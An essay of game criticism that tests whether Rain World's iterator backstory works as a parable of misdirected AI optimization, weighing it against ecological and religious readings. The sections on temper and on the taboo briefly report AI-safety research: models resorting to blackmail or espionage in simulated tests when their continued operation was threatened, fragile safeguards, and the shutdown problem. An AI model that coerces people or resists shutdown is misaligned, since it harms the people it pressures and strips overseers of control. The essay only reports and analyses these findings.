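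Universal Paperclips, also from 2017, is much more open about this theme. Frank Lantz based it on a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in a 2003 paper, as the essay *2017: Universal Paperclips* recounts. Rain World's developers, Joar Jakobsson and James Therrien, seem never to have named such a source. They have talked about ruins, symbols and animals, but apparently not about what the iterators stand for. When Jakobsson talks about AI, he means the lizards. Andriano and Caracciolo (2025) quote him in *Metroidvania Ecologies*, a scholarly article on how two games treat nonhuman life, as saying that the AI creatures "exist in their own right" and not just as obstacles. They contrast this kind of AI with language models, which learn from human writing, and mention the iterators mainly as the cause of the rain.

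The developers' silence doesn't rule out the parable. When Heterotopias traced the game's ruins to Seoul, Jakobsson never confirmed that he had drawn on his memories of the city, but he nodded along as if he were learning something about his own subconscious. He might well respond the same way to the paperclip reading, but that would be weak evidence for it.

Testing the reading of the story as a parable of misdirected optimization requires reconstructing the argument for it, which needs four premises: the builders gave the machines an open-ended goal, the search destroyed things the goal did not cover, Pebbles pursued a goal to the point of ruin, and the damage came from the power of the search rather than from his character.

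### A goal nobody can read

The iterators' goal was open-ended, since the game mentions no deadline for it. But a parable of misdirected optimization needs a gap between what people asked for and what they wanted, and the game never shows the original instructions. The paperclip story states its objective in one line, so readers can see what it leaves out. Players of Rain World have only the triple affirmative, which describes how to report a success, and a few statements of purpose.

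The fullest of these is in the pearl from the approach to the Wall, where the builders describe Pebbles as "a Gift of Charity from Us to The World". They explain that the world is mostly rock, gas, dull-witted bugs and microbes and can't reach enlightenment by itself, so they have obligations toward it. This makes clear who was supposed to benefit, but it reads like a dedication plaque, and the actual instructions may have included pages of restrictions. The taboos show that the builders did think about what their machines should not do, even if mostly about the machines' own cells.

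*A Story in Everything* defines the iterators' one goal as achieving the triple affirmative, which could support a sharper argument. If the builders had made the signal itself the goal, an iterator could have satisfied them by sending it without a solution. Sliver of Straw's unexplained broadcast would then be the clearest case of misdirected optimization in the game, and Pebbles would matter much less to the argument. No fan seems to have argued this, and the base game gives it little support. Moon treats the signal as a way of announcing a solution. The other iterators also put great effort into finding out what Sliver had known, instead of copying her broadcast, which any of them could have done.

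### Who paid for the search

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) describes an old worry in AI safety, that a system may do harm precisely because it pursues its assigned objective effectively. Harmful side effects are one form of this, and the iterators' rain looks like an example. TV Tropes hints at the comparison without using these terms.

However, the builders could see what the rain was doing. They moved higher up and went on building, and Pebbles himself was one of the later machines. Since the builders kept ordering more machines, it is hard to say that the machines overlooked something their builders cared about. They may have regretted losing the surface but accepted it. That would fit their beliefs, since people who hope to release every living thing from the world have less reason to maintain it.

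The animals on the ground suffered most of the harm, though they were among the intended beneficiaries. As far as anyone can tell, the goal included only their eventual release. A lizard that drowned in the meantime would be reborn anyway. This is probably the best support for the second premise, that a goal can cover every living thing and still give no weight to how any of them lives. But the builders' doctrine seems to have omitted the same thing, so a machine that ignored the animals' lives would have been following its makers faithfully. Players, who have come to like the animals, see the goal as misdirected, but the people who set it may not have.

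Andriano and Caracciolo read the backstory as an ecological disaster, brought on by a civilization that failed to respect and understand what one species does to an ecosystem. Their reading doesn't depend on the machines' goal. Aurora Miller, a student columnist, similarly compared the rain to weather disasters caused by climate change. The ecological reading explains the rain better than the optimization reading does, because any industry that boiled off enough water would have caused the same floods, whatever it was making. It also suits a game whose animals remain active off screen.

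The story does not fit the parable perfectly. Andriano and Caracciolo attribute the ruin of the surface to pollution, although the iterators give off water vapor. The builders could no longer live on the surface, but it is full of life, including lizards.

### A machine that gave up its task

Moon's collapse is a better example of a side effect than the rain. Pebbles wanted water and had no apparent wish to hurt her. He kept taking it while she tried to reach him, as one would expect a paperclip maximizer to do.

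But Pebbles was no longer doing what his builders had asked. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous partly because it never considers whether anyone still wants paperclips. Pebbles did consider whether anyone still wanted his problem solved, and decided that nobody did. *A Story in Everything* quotes a description from the Rain World Wiki in which the builders' departure leaves him with a problem that, "in his eyes, no longer needed to be solved". He then sought his own release. Over-literal obedience therefore doesn't explain what he did, and a more obedient Pebbles would probably have left Moon her water.

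A defender of the reading could switch to another worry that Sornette and colleagues list, that a system working with growing autonomy may drift away from its original goal. That describes Pebbles much better. But the builders' mistake would then be leaving a mind alone with a hopeless job and expecting it to carry on, rather than wording the goal badly. And once Pebbles had chosen his new goal, it matched what he wanted, which was to get out. The experiment failed because he lost control of some living tissue.

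Downpour offers more support for the optimization reading. In the Artificer's campaign, Pebbles contrasts the slugcat's chains, which are its natural urges, with his own, which are a duty to his creators. He adds that the builders made his kind unable to ascend, because an iterator's mind, a mixture of microbes, machinery and electronics, is not its own. This makes him sound much more like a machine bound to its function. Some players object that the speech contradicts the base game, in which iterators are organisms restrained by a taboo in their cells. They have a point, and the speech is weak evidence about Pebbles in the base game.

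### Temper and circumstances

The fourth premise blames powerful search rather than Pebbles's character. In a related argument about language models, Sornette and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to diagnose bad character when a model uses threats or blackmail in a test. In their view, the model has learned from human writing how people behave when one side has great leverage or few ways out, and it reproduces that pattern when a test puts it in a similar position.

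The game makes it hard to ignore Pebbles's character. In the conversation about the maze he is tired, proud and angry with the builders for leaving, and he responds to Moon's forced message with rage. A paperclip maximizer has no feelings about its work and wouldn't feel guilty afterward, but Pebbles seems to feel guilty when the Hunter visits him. The other iterators had the same task and, presumably, the same taboos, and the builders abandoned them too. Many did badly, but the game names no other iterator that drained its neighbor's water, and Seven Red Suns, at least in the base game, advised patience.

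The defender can still reasonably reply that the arithmetic of the maze applies to disasters as well as solutions. Given enough iterators and time, one of them will almost certainly do something ruinous, and its temper matters little to whoever planned the system. Power matters too, since a slugcat with the same temper could not have drained the groundwater.

But the choice between search and character leaves out Pebbles's situation, which the text stresses at least as much. His makers had gone, his work seemed pointless, and he could not leave the building because it was his own body. Sornette and colleagues' account fits this rather well, since they expect trouble when the stakes are high and there are few ways out. The fit is only partial, because their models learn coercive habits from human texts, while the game doesn't explain how iterators learn anything.

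### The taboo and the off switch

Developers train safeguards into AI models to suppress harmful behavior. Sornette and colleagues consider these safeguards essential but fragile, because they depend on context and may fail when incentives shift. They also warn that a prohibition that conflicts with what a system has otherwise learned can make the system unstable and produce new, unintended behavior.

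The self-destruction taboo resembles such a safeguard. It held against direct tampering, but the gold pearl offered a way around it. It also conflicted with the task Pebbles's builders gave him, since they told him to find a way out for all living things but forbade him to take one. The Rot could then stand for the unintended behavior. No fan seems to have drawn this comparison, and it is weakened by the fact that developers build safeguards to protect people from the model, while the game doesn't explain whom the taboo protected. At first it probably protected the people in the city on his roof, who would have died with him. By the time of the experiment they had left, and the taboo was causing harm. If Pebbles had been able to end his own life, he would have had no reason to use four times his normal water.

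This leads to the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable system that will let people switch it off. Sornette and colleagues cite simulated tests by the AI company Anthropic in which many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when faced with conflicting goals or threats to their continued operation. The usual explanation for such resistance is that a machine can't achieve its objective once it is off. In Rain World the situation is reversed, because Pebbles wants to stop and his makers have forbidden it.

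*This World Wants to Die*, Video Highlight's summary of a video essay by the YouTube channel Tale Foundry, describes the taboo as a cruel irony because the iterators understand perfectly well why someone might wish to ascend. The summary doesn't mention the parallel with AI shutdown or a second irony. The builders counted self-preservation among the five urges that tie a creature to the cycle and tried to rid themselves of it, yet they wrote a compulsory version of it into every cell of their machines. They installed this drive on purpose, whereas AI safety researchers worry that a system might acquire one without anyone asking for it.

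### Striving, acceptance and knowledge

The Buddhist reading has the most textual support of the religious ones. Buddhist teaching holds that craving keeps beings in the cycle of rebirth. TV Tropes points to the builders' concern with reincarnation and with shedding earthly desires, and to their clothing, which looks South Asian. Sam Zucchi's essay *Rain World's Brutal Metaphysics* (2018), in the magazine Unwinnable, treats the circle of life in the game as "a lived reality" rather than a metaphor for an ecosystem. Moon's remark that the builders regarded striving as a vice also fits this reading.

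On this reading, Pebbles fails because he wants to get out more desperately than anyone else. If striving itself is the trap, rewording his instructions would not have helped, whereas on the optimization reading a better goal could have saved him.

A Tumblr essay, *There's Something So Telling About How The Rain World Fandom At Large*, interprets ascension more gently, as acceptance, a readiness to leave because one has done what one wanted to do. It suggests that ascension can also be read as an allegory of grief, in which the Echoes are people who still miss some part of their lives. The essay criticizes fans who call the builders cruel or a suicide cult, arguing that they are judging an unfamiliar religion by Christian standards. The white pearls, which hold everyday records, support this kinder view. They include a faint family portrait, someone's seventy-one lucky numbers, what may be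 a shopping list and an account of a very tasty meal, recorded for posterity. They also count against the bleaker picture in Video Highlight's summary, where the builders are malnourished and dread becoming Echoes.

If ascension is acceptance, then the Great Problem was hopeless from the start, because nobody can engineer acceptance on behalf of a microbe. Void Fluid complicates this reading. The builders promoted bathing in it as a way to leave the cycle, and it seems to have worked for most who tried, which suggests that leaving takes less wisdom than the essay implies. The slugcat also fits a Buddhist reading poorly, since it leaves the cycle after a long stretch of eating, fleeing and occasionally spearing other creatures.

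Some fans prefer a Gnostic reading. The Gnostics were religious groups of the early centuries AD. Many of them believed that a lesser god, the demiurge, had made the material world, and that secret knowledge could free the soul from it. Fans have cast the giant worms of the Void Sea as the demiurge and the iterators as their inverse. This fits the game's world, which is a trap that the slugcat escapes by following directions from a higher being. But the known texts of the base game don't mention anyone who made the cycle, and its worm carries the slugcat out, which a being that traps souls would not be expected to do. Downpour's worm fits better, because it refuses to take the Artificer.

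### Moon and Pebbles

Many players care less about what the iterators stand for than about what one of them did to the other. The TV Tropes entry uses the name "Big Sister Moon", and fans discuss whether Moon and Pebbles really count as siblings. Machines have no parents, so "sibling" can only be figurative. The base game does indicate that Moon is the senior of two close neighbors and that she tried to reach Pebbles before she gave him an order. The names are weaker evidence. *A Story in Everything* suggests that the builders called her Looks to the Moon because they hoped she would look to Pebbles, her "moon", for support, but they built her long before him.

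The way the game introduces Moon does much to support the personal reading. The white motes around her head are her last neuron flies, which a slugcat can eat. A writer for Into the Spine (2024) describes reaching for one, and Moon screamed and turned away. "This is a person. I might have hurt her," the writer thought, and ran. On a second visit, the writer was short of food but still left the flies alone. A hungry player is a little like Pebbles, able to take something that Moon needs more than they do.

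According to TV Tropes, a slugcat that eats one of Moon's neuron flies loses the guidance of the Overseers. If it brings her replacements, Moon eventually forgives it, explaining that she can hardly blame a speechless animal that doesn't know right from wrong. Pebbles has no such excuse, since he could understand every word she sent him. The original game makes Moon the player's main source of history and gives her the chance to be kind to somebody who has hurt her. A parable about optimization would need her only to show the damage done, and could have left her out of sight.

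The reconciliation between the two iterators comes mostly from the Downpour expansion. TV Tropes calls it a "spiritual antithesis" to the base game, because the original presents a dying world as something to fear and escape, while the expansion shows what it means to love one. In the Rivulet's campaign, the power cell from Pebbles lets Moon speak with him one last time. The original game has no such scene, and the player only meets the two separately.
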